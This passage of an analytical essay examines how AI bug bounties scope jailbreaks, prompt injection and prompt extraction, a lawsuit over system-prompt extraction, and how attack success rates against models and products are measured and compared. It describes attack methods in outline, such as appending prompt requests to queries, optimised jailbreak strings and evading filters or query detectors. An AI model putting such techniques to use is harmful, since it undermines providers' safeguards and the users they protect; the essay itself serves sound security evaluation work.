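| Prompt injection against another user | Depends on the harm | Included if it changes the victim's account or affects decisions about the victim | Included if it works at least half the time | Not named |
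| Prompt extraction | Privacy | Included if the prompt holds sensitive information | Perhaps, as proprietary information | Not named |
| Parameter theft | Privacy, or outside the scheme if by break-in | Included if exact and confidential | Probably, as proprietary information | Not named |

Google's criteria depend more on harm than on technique. An input that reliably fools a classifier counts if the classifier is a security control, as Magika was in Gmail. Mistakes that lead to no plausible harm don't count, so the panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon would probably not have earned a bounty. The rule on system prompts is close to OWASP's advice not to keep secrets in them. Getting the garden shop's assistant to recite its thirty-day refund rule would not qualify, but getting it to reveal a password might.

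The same approach excludes some well-known research results. Google pays for extracted training data only if it is sensitive and not public. When researchers got ChatGPT to output its training data, they could confirm copying only by finding the text on the public web, so most of what they recovered would not have qualified. An attack counts as model theft only if it recovers the exact architecture or parameters of a confidential model, which excludes a distilled copy. The last layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered is harder to classify, because they found its width exactly but its parameters only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

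In October 2025, Google moved these rules into a dedicated AI programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. But it includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, or that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do either. Presumably a prompt injection qualifies if it causes one of these harms and is excluded if it affects only what the model writes.

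The size of the reward also depends on who is paying. Google offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account in one of its main products. It pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, which groups model theft with "smaller issues". Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays for flaws in many companies' models, puts parameter theft at the top of its scale. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $15,000 for it, $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for a system prompt. However, it marks prompt extraction as not applicable for every model it lists, so the $100 may be hard to earn.

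0DIN describes all of these as vulnerabilities of "the model itself". It puts escapes from a code sandbox in the same category, although a sandbox is separate software that would be just as weak if a person typed the commands. OpenAI treats the sandbox as part of its product. Its security programme excludes running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, because that is an intended feature, and asks anyone who claims to have escaped for proof. The ability to run commands would therefore not be enough for the remote shell that Check Point's researchers opened in ChatGPT's container to count, and the hidden channel to the outside was the more serious flaw.

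### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

In its 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. First, jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm difficult to assess. Second, Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Third, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing all of them may be infeasible.

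The first reason is the weakest, because if a customer obtains a usable recipe for poison, the likely victim is somebody outside the conversation. The recipe may be available elsewhere, and Google's 2023 criteria do exclude harmful answers that people can already find online, but that justifies excluding only some jailbreaks. Google also says in the same review that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

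Duplicate reports are a problem for bug bounties because different exploits can use the same vulnerability. Anthropic's public programme pays a single bounty when several reported flaws have one underlying cause. That rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters whether a prompt that tells a sad story and one that sets up a role play exploit the same vulnerability. A company could pay thousands of people for one vulnerability, or refuse to pay someone who had found a new one.

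In its security programme, OpenAI gives a reason similar to Google's third: model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asks people to report these problems on a separate form so that its researchers can use the reports to improve the model. Google made a similar arrangement in 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, say that people should report worrying content through the product's feedback button because it records details such as the model version. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and plan further training for the whole model.

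The repair test determines which team handles a report. If a change to the product's code or settings would fix the problem, the report goes to the security team, which pays for it. If the model needs more training, the report goes to a different team, which usually doesn't pay. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rule, even though it covers problems that aren't conventional security flaws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must describe a design or implementation issue that OpenAI can address through clear steps.

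The companies' position is reasonable for a bounty programme. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of its other programmes. The rate might have been lower if Google had also invited reports of chatbots saying rude things.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs fixing, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature. For example, a social network may let people upload their contacts to find friends, and a spammer may use this to build a database of users. The network can keep the feature but limit how many contacts each person may look up. Google pays for reports of such risks. A jailbreak resembles an abuse risk in some ways, since it exploits a model's ability to follow unusual instructions, and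 limiting attempts may help.

#### A bounty for jailbreaks

A company can pay for jailbreaks if it defines them narrowly, as Anthropic does. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic gives a set of questions about biological threats only to participants it has accepted, and they have to get detailed answers from the model. Anthropic then grades the answers for detail and accuracy.

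The fixed questions deal with much of Google's difficulty. They make the harm easier to judge, and a technique that gets the model to answer many of them is more likely to reveal a general weakness than one that works on a single question. Anthropic still has to decide whether a technique is new, and it has sole discretion over whether the answers reveal enough harmful information to earn a reward. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't easily check how many jailbreaks the programme has found or how Anthropic judged them.

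The target in this programme is the product, or at least a large part of it. Anthropic gives participants free access to its most advanced model together with the classifiers that protect it, and says it wants jailbreaks that get past those classifiers. A report that earns $35,000 therefore shows that the model and classifiers together failed. With the classifiers off, the model might have answered the same questions without any special technique.

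OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. It excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Both companies are most willing to pay for jailbreaks that produce harms they have chosen in advance, which leaves out many jailbreaks that matter to their customers. For example, Anthropic's jailbreak programme would not reward a customer for even a reliable way of talking the garden shop's assistant into an undeserved refund.

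#### How often an attack has to work

OpenAI's public bug bounty programme for safety issues covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this threshold is far too high because a less reliable attack can still do substantial damage. For example, an attacker who emails the same planted instruction to 500 employees can do damage even if it fails against most of their AI agents.

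The threshold does make reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give the company a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the company needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Google's staff write in their 2024 review that when a reported attack fails, they can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

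A company could instead ask the person reporting a rare attack for evidence, such as a log of 1,000 attempts with 12 successes. The forum post quotes a rule that seems to allow this, under which OpenAI accepts unreliable exploits if the result is serious and the researcher can show it wasn't a fluke. So the 50% threshold may be less strict in practice than OpenAI's announcement suggests.

#### Excluded acts can still be attacks

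These rules don't define what counts as an attack. Anthropic's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but it also excludes phishing, denial of service, account takeovers and break-ins that involve an insider, all of which security engineers would call attacks. Anthropic leaves these out for practical reasons, since it doesn't want strangers tricking its employees or overloading its servers to earn a reward.

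Some exclusions reflect a judgement about who is responsible. Claude Code has a mode that lets it edit any file in the user's working folder without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic says the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this, and doesn't count it as a vulnerability in Claude Code. If a planted instruction caused the edit, that would still be an attack on the user, but it would have succeeded partly because of the user's configuration.

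### The EU's duties for models and systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and protect it and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

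If a recruitment company builds such software on a rented model, the model's provider may have to test the model under Article 55, while the company has to make its own system robust under Article 15. The garden shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it even if its model's provider had duties under Article 55.

The Act divides duties by what each company provides, not by where a flaw is. If a thief copies a model's parameters from an unpatched server, the failure concerns the provider's duty to protect its model, even though the flaw is in the server. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, even though the resulting error is in the model. The recruitment company may be unable to retrain the model, so it might have to meet this requirement with filters, human checks or a different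 provider.

Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This wording fits the rival who guesses a password more closely than it fits an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, since the company invited the applicant to upload it. The applicant might still count as unauthorised, because the invitation didn't extend to controlling how the software ranks the CV. The article also refers separately to inputs designed to make a model err, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to cover such cases.

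### A lawsuit over a system prompt

OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers doctors' questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts on 26 February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence accused Pathway of repeated "cyberattacks" to obtain the tool's full system prompt. Some of the alleged attempts added a request for the prompt to an ordinary medical question.

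The complaint also alleged something more like a conventional intrusion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), the company claimed that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past OpenEvidence's restriction of its tool to medical use. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) lists claims of trade-secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract and hacking to reach copyrighted material.

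These claims depend on different facts. The false identity matters most to the computer fraud claim, which might succeed even if the model never revealed anything. The contract claim depends on what the user agreed to. The trade-secret claim would have required the court to consider whether the prompt was a secret. Bloomberg Law noted that how easily a model reveals information may indicate that the prompt wasn't one. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) raised the same question about a later OpenEvidence suit.

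US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable, though not necessarily perfect, measures to keep it secret. A defendant could cite OWASP's advice and the experiment in which 82% of models revealed a secret code to argue that instructing a model not to reveal something isn't a reasonable measure. OpenEvidence could answer that it also restricted who could use the tool.

Steptoe, another law firm, describes prompt injection and model extraction in these disputes as effectively reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. Federal trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The alleged impersonation might therefore have mattered more than the wording of any prompt.

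It is also unclear how much Pathway obtained. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* says the complaint alleges dozens of attempts. In June 2025, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it an attempt to thwart competition "based solely on speculation". Under Shirey's definition, a failed attempt is still an attack. But a trade-secret claim generally requires that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret, so the court would have faced the same problem as researchers who must show that an extracted prompt is real.

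The case ended before a court could resolve these questions. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* says it "ended shortly after it was filed" and contrasts it with cases decided on the merits. OpenEvidence brought a similar suit against Doximity on 20 June 2025. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets* reports that the Doximity suit also names Pathway. OpenEvidence sued a third competitor, Vera Health, in California the same month. That case settled on undisclosed terms, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*.

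Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* points out that the Pathway and Doximity suits both allege impersonation of authorised users. Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might therefore not settle whether a doctor with a legitimate account may ask the tool for its system prompt.

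## What a robustness score measures

A bounty programme or a court usually judges one attack at a time. Developers and researchers more often try hundreds of attacks and publish a single score, such as the share that succeeded. A model with a lower share than another may not be more robust, because testers can differ in what they attack, how often they try and what they count as a success.

### Robustness as a relation

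People call a coffee machine robust if it generally works, without listing what it has to withstand. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, consider this too vague for machine learning. They define robustness as a relation with four parts: a property T that should stay stable, something else M that changes, a domain D of changes that count, and a tolerance α for how far the property may move. T is robust to M if

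d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where T_m is the property after someone sets M to m, and d measures the difference. The right tolerance depends on the use. A model that helps doctors make decisions should have a lower one than a model that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Freiesleben and Grote call T the "robustness target". T is a property, such as accuracy, so a tester also has to specify what it is a property of. For the garden shop's assistant, that could be the model or the whole product.

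| | Model, given the shop's rules | Whole product |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Promises no refund after thirty days | Pays no refund after thirty days |
| Changes | Any message of up to 500 words | The same, plus planted reviews and stolen passwords |
| Tolerance | One broken promise in 1,000 conversations | No wrong payments |

If the refund tool checks the order record, the product may pay no wrong refunds even though the model's replies often promise them. A claim that the assistant is "99.9% robust" is therefore incomplete, because it could refer to the model's replies or to the refunds the product pays.

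The requirement "for every m in D" also sets a standard that no test of this kind can fully check, because the tester tries only a sample, while the attacker chooses m and needs only one that works. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but a method that nobody tried could still work every time.

### How a filter can reverse a ranking

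Suppose testers make the same 1,000 jailbreak attempts against two models. Model A fails on 300 of them and model B on 600. Each developer then adds a filter to its product.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the model | 300 | 600 |
| Share of those that the filter stops | 95% | 99% |
| Attempts that beat the product | 15 | 6 |

Model A is more robust than model B, but B's product is more robust than A's, so either company could truthfully advertise itself as the leader in robustness.

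B's lead is fragile. If its filter stopped 97% of the successful attempts instead of 99%, 18 would get through and A would be ahead again. The lead could also be due to chance. If the two products were equally robust, a gap of nine or more would still appear in about 6% of such comparisons. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 300 and 600. Because good safeguards leave few successes to count, testers may need many more attempts to compare products than to compare models.

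These figures also assume that the attackers didn't try to evade the filters. If they learn to disguise their requests so that A's filter stops only half of the attempts that beat the model, 150 get through, ten times as many as before, although model A hasn't changed. If they learn to evade B's filter equally well, 300 get through product B, and the products rank in the same order as the models.

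If a share m of attempts beats the model and the filter stops a share s of those, a share m(1 − s) beats the product. The value of s depends on the attempts as well as the filter. A string of gibberish might often fool a model but be easy for a filter to recognise. A politely worded question might fool model A only 20% of the time but never trigger its filter, so 200 of 1,000 attempts would beat the product. The attack that does best in tests of the model may therefore be a poor choice against the product.

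### Traffic signs and real cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a traffic sign from a model. In the original papers, each attack also fooled models it was not built for, with an average success rate of 51.6%.

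The researchers used two publicly available models to make the stickers, as substitutes for the cars' unknown ones. On a rooftop car park, they drove four recent car models at 5 mph past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. One car could recognise both kinds of sign and the others one each, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. They tried each combination three times. The cars recognised all the unaltered signs they were tested on.

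Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%. In both, a sticker hid a stop sign from the same car all three times. Two of the six stop sign stickers worked on that car and no sticker worked on the other three cars, so the 6.67% average doesn't describe any of them.

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for as little as one second, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they drove on, these three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the car's approach, while one that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

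Suppose a car approaches a sign over k stretches of road, each long enough for it to detect and memorise the sign, and an attack works in each stretch with independent probability x. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability x^k, while a false sign has to work in at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^k. For x = 0.5 and k = 5, the probabilities are about 3% and 97%. Researchers had usually averaged the results over all video frames, which would give 50% for both attacks.

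Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate how well the attacks would work if laboratory models had such a memory. The last two columns of the table are for an attacker who has the model's parameters.

| Attack | Success on other models, original paper | Combinations that worked on cars | Average over distances | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
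| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 sticker hid the sign almost every time from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and a car that remembers the signs it has detected needs to see a sign clearly only once. Accounting for this memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. By the usual average, the SIB hiding attack was about three times as successful as a false-sign attack from the same team. With memory included, the estimated success rates are 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for faking one.

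These estimates treat the stretches of road as independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres may well work at 15 too, so the true hiding rates could be higher.

The memory also can't explain all of the gap between the laboratory and the cars. The only car without it resisted every sticker, and both successes were against a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call the memory one potential major factor. The substitutes may also differ too much from the cars' models, which the researchers couldn't examine. FTE, the attack with the best published results, failed on every car, so a high success rate on laboratory models was a poor guide even to which attack would work on the cars.

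An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. The two results are compatible because one car's vulnerability doesn't show that others are vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues also found a vulnerable car.

### Prompt injection with and without safeguards

Developers can compare a model with its product more directly than outsiders can, because they can switch off their own safeguards. They publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran before releasing a model. The table shows success rates for prompt injection against several of Anthropic's Claude models. The Opus figures come from two 2026 system cards, as VentureBeat reported in articles on Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. The others come from a chart Anthropic published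 about its browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | Successful attempts | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5, browser | Successful attempts | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical desktop | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |

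Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 when the models were tested alone and slightly worse when they were tested with safeguards, like models A and B in the example above. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because each figure comes from between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts and chance could easily account for the difference between 1.9% and 2.4%.

The figures without safeguards for Opus 4.8 and the older Haiku 4.5 come from different tests, so the much higher rate for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that it is easier to attack. In the test that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7%, so Opus 4.8 was an improvement.

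The safeguards seem to help Opus 4.8 greatly and Opus 4.6 only a little, but much of this difference could come from the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. The setting also matters. When Anthropic attacked Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

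Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

Customers may rarely see that weakness. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, and a classifier checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The low refusal rate is therefore a result about the model, and using it to score the product would be a mistake.

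Some tests target something between the model alone and the full product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests. Anthropic ran this test with a nearly final version of the Claude.ai system prompt, but without the real-time monitoring that protects the finished product. A company that uses Haiku 5.5 with its own system prompt can't assume it will get the same result.

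OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat reports that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in only one section, on known attacks against connectors, and gives a robustness score where higher is better. Subtracting the score from 100% would give a failure rate, but only for attacks OpenAI knew about. A developer is most likely to have prepared its model for known attacks, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to new ones.

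### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately.

One of their examples fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, a model with published parameters, and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one, GCG. GCG took 500 steps to optimise a string of text to add to each harmful request, then generated one reply. The new method left the request unchanged but generated 392 replies, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success.

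With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of a harmful reply on each try becomes a 98% chance of getting at least one. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest letting GCG try 392 of the strings it produced during its search.

The name "attack success rate" makes such mistakes easier because it sounds like the share of attempts that succeed, but many papers report the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Much of an elaborate jailbreak's score may therefore come from the number of attempts.

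These methods also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can type a message could add a GCG string to it, but a customer of the garden shop can't change the assistant's temperature setting.

Testers can't reliably calculate an attack's success rate over many attempts from its rate for one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate per attempt would give about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios but succeed within a few attempts in others. Testers therefore have to measure the rate for the number of attempts they care about.

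#### What the judge counts

Comparing two attack success rates can be misleading, even when they count the same thing, if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

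The following error rates would produce that result for 100 replies from each system, 50 of them real successes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on system B most of them count a failed attack as a success. Real judges can also make different kinds of mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models. Few jailbreak studies report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

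The choice of requests can also inflate a score. A set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it probably breaks no provider's policy, but a test that uses this set counts the answer as a successful attack.

#### A better comparison

The Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), avoids some of these problems by comparing models on one benchmark with the same number of attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are much harder to explain by differences in method than the gap between 31% and 89%.

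The 2.0% figure isn't the success rate of prompt injection against Opus 5 in general. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate against browser agents across 129 scenarios. That is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate for scenarios of that kind could still be about 2%.

### Closed products

Outsiders see only the inputs and outputs of a closed product. Suppose a researcher's attack on a chatbot works in 12 of 100 attempts on Monday and 2 of 100 on Friday. The provider may have retrained the model, added a filter, reworded the system prompt or flagged the researcher's account. The researcher can't tell which, and so can't say whether Monday's attacks worked because of a weakness in the model or in the product around it.

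In Anthropic's chart for Claude for Chrome, attacks on Haiku 4.5 succeeded 11.1% of the time with an older set of safeguards and 2.4% of the time with an improved set. An outsider who tested the product before and after such a change, without knowing about it, might conclude that the model itself had become more robust.

If the interface reveals enough of the model's scores, Finlayson and colleagues' signature method might detect that a provider has retrained its model, but it would not detect a new filter.

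Two people can also use different products under the same model name on the same day. Anthropic prevents some Opus 5.5 customers from editing the model's earlier context. According to Help Net Security, this applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. An attack that rewrites the model's previous replies might succeed from an older account and fail from a newer one, so two researchers who report opposite results may both be right.

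Announced changes can also make comparisons harder. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports that Anthropic asks developers to retest their effort settings, which control how much work the model does on a task. A tester who changes only the model's name may therefore be comparing two configurations as well as two models.

Filters also affect comparisons between companies. Anthropic can switch off its own filters, but not any that OpenAI applies to every request for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 20.0% could therefore be a result for the model alone or for the model plus filters that only OpenAI knows about.

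Reproducing a result is harder still when researchers leave out details. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three traffic sign attacks because nobody had released the code, and one rebuilt attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. The FTE paper reported a successful attack on a commercial car but didn't name the car, so when FTE failed on all four of their own cars, Wang and colleagues couldn't test it on the original one.

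The researchers' own result has the same limitation. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four cars they tested, and listed five possible models instead. Another team might have to test all five to find the vulnerable one. The researchers had also warned its manufacturer, which may have fixed the vulnerability by then.

Publishing a model's parameters solves part of this problem because anyone can download the same model and test it again. But other researchers also need to know how the original team calculated its score. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code.

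### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report states six things. The examples describe an imaginary test of the garden shop's assistant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and version | The whole assistant, as customers used it from 3 to 5 October, with the provider's September model |
| Configuration | The system prompt (printed in full), temperature 0.5, all filters on |
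| Access | One customer account, with no sight of the system prompt or the parameters |
| Attempts allowed | 20 for each purchase, in fresh conversations, with new wording after each refusal |
| Goal | A promise to refund a purchase made more than thirty days ago |
| Who judged success | Two employees who read every reply, with a third to settle disagreements |

Suppose the testers make 1,000 attempts using 50 old purchases and get nine refund promises, covering six of the purchases. The success rate is 0.9% if they count attempts and 12% if they count purchases. Both figures are correct, but a shop that published only the lower one would mislead customers and competitors about what a persistent person can achieve.

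The testers should also keep a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. With all 1,000 replies, someone else could calculate either rate, or check how many of the nine promises a stricter judge would accept.

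## Whether to test the model alone or the whole product

Most research on adversarial examples tests the model alone. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues described the usual standard, under which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. They doubted that this standard fits real deployments, and other security researchers have since argued that it holds back work on defences. Supporters and critics of the standard disagree partly about facts, such as how often attackers can see a model's parameters, and partly about the purpose of testing.

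### Why researchers take the product away

Researchers test the model alone largely because so many defences have failed under serious attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference and got past seven. Some defences had stopped earlier attacks only by spoiling the gradient those attacks relied on.

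Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before passing the picture to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the standard attack no direction. The defence looks excellent in a test that uses only that attack. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then check whether the resulting picture still fools the model with the rounding switched on.

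Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, also asks researchers to assume that the attacker knows the defence. In 2025, researchers again found that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Another reason is that one product can hide a flaw that another exposes. The garden shop's refund tool may block refunds that its assistant wrongly promises, but a second shop that rents the same model without such a check will lose money. The provider can test the model that all its customers share, even though it can't test every customer's product.

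If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the product. Filters, accounts and rate limits don't apply to a downloaded copy, so testers who test only the developer's own chatbot learn little about what people can do with that copy. Attackers can also use a downloaded copy to prepare an attack on a product, as Nasr and colleagues did with Magika and Gmail.

### Access that an attacker may not have

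Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that testing the model alone is too generous to attackers and too strict with defenders. The attacker can query the model without limit, and nobody notices or responds. A defence has to be nearly perfect and built into the model, because the test removes everything else that might help. They counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind at two major security conferences in 2023, and only four on defences. That count fits their complaint about reviewers, but it would also be expected if most of the proposed defences didn't work.

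Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The software's model examines a week's log of who opened which patient's records, about 82,500 accesses on average, and flags unusual ones. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a particular record and makes other requests as cover. The original researchers assumed the attacker had the model's parameters and knew all or part of the log. With the whole log, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the target record and 100% for the covering requests. With only part of it, the figures fell to 70% and 25%.

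Eykholt and colleagues doubt that a doctor could get even that far. By their calculation, the attacker has to know 30% of the log, or 24,749 accesses. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 accesses in a seven-day week and have to work out the other 24,609. The doctor would also need to get hold of the security model, which the IT department presumably runs, and send it many queries without anyone noticing. An IT employee might manage this, but could also bypass the model altogether.

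The estimate of 140 is rough, because it counts one access per patient and ignores what the doctor sees of colleagues' work, but even ten times as many would be far too few. A better reply is that secret parameters can leak. Security researchers once found source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server, and an attacker could have used them to download information about its models. Eykholt and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of ordinary security. But if an attacker had downloaded that information, the company would have needed a model that could withstand people who had studied it.

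### How visible the preparation is

An attacker who doesn't already have a working adversarial example usually needs several attempts to make one. Eykholt and colleagues measured how easily a product could detect those attempts. They attacked two versions of a classifier of small photographs, one trained normally and one also trained on altered pictures. One attack used the model's gradient, and the other used only its scores. They ran each attack on each version 100 times without a detector and 100 times with one called Blacklight, which compared each new picture with the last 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them.

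| Training | Attack | Average queries needed without a detector | Successes without a detector | Successes with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 7 | 100 | 41 |
| With altered pictures | Gradient | 21 | 100 | 7 |
| Ordinary | Scores only | 63 | 100 | 24 |
| With altered pictures | Scores only | 72 | 100 | 13 |

The detector only has to notice that somebody keeps sending near-copies of a picture, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. It doesn't have to judge whether the picture would fool the model. The table also suggests that the two kinds of defence help each other. The detector stopped 59 of the gradient attacks on the ordinary model and 93 of those on the model with extra training, because that model usually took more attempts to fool, which gave the detector more near-copies to notice. A test of the model alone would not show this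 benefit.

The query counts are hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. The gradient attack always succeeded eventually in these trials, but in a conventional test it failed on about 62% of the pictures that the specially trained model normally got right. The simulated attackers may have been allowed to change the pictures more than the conventional test permits.

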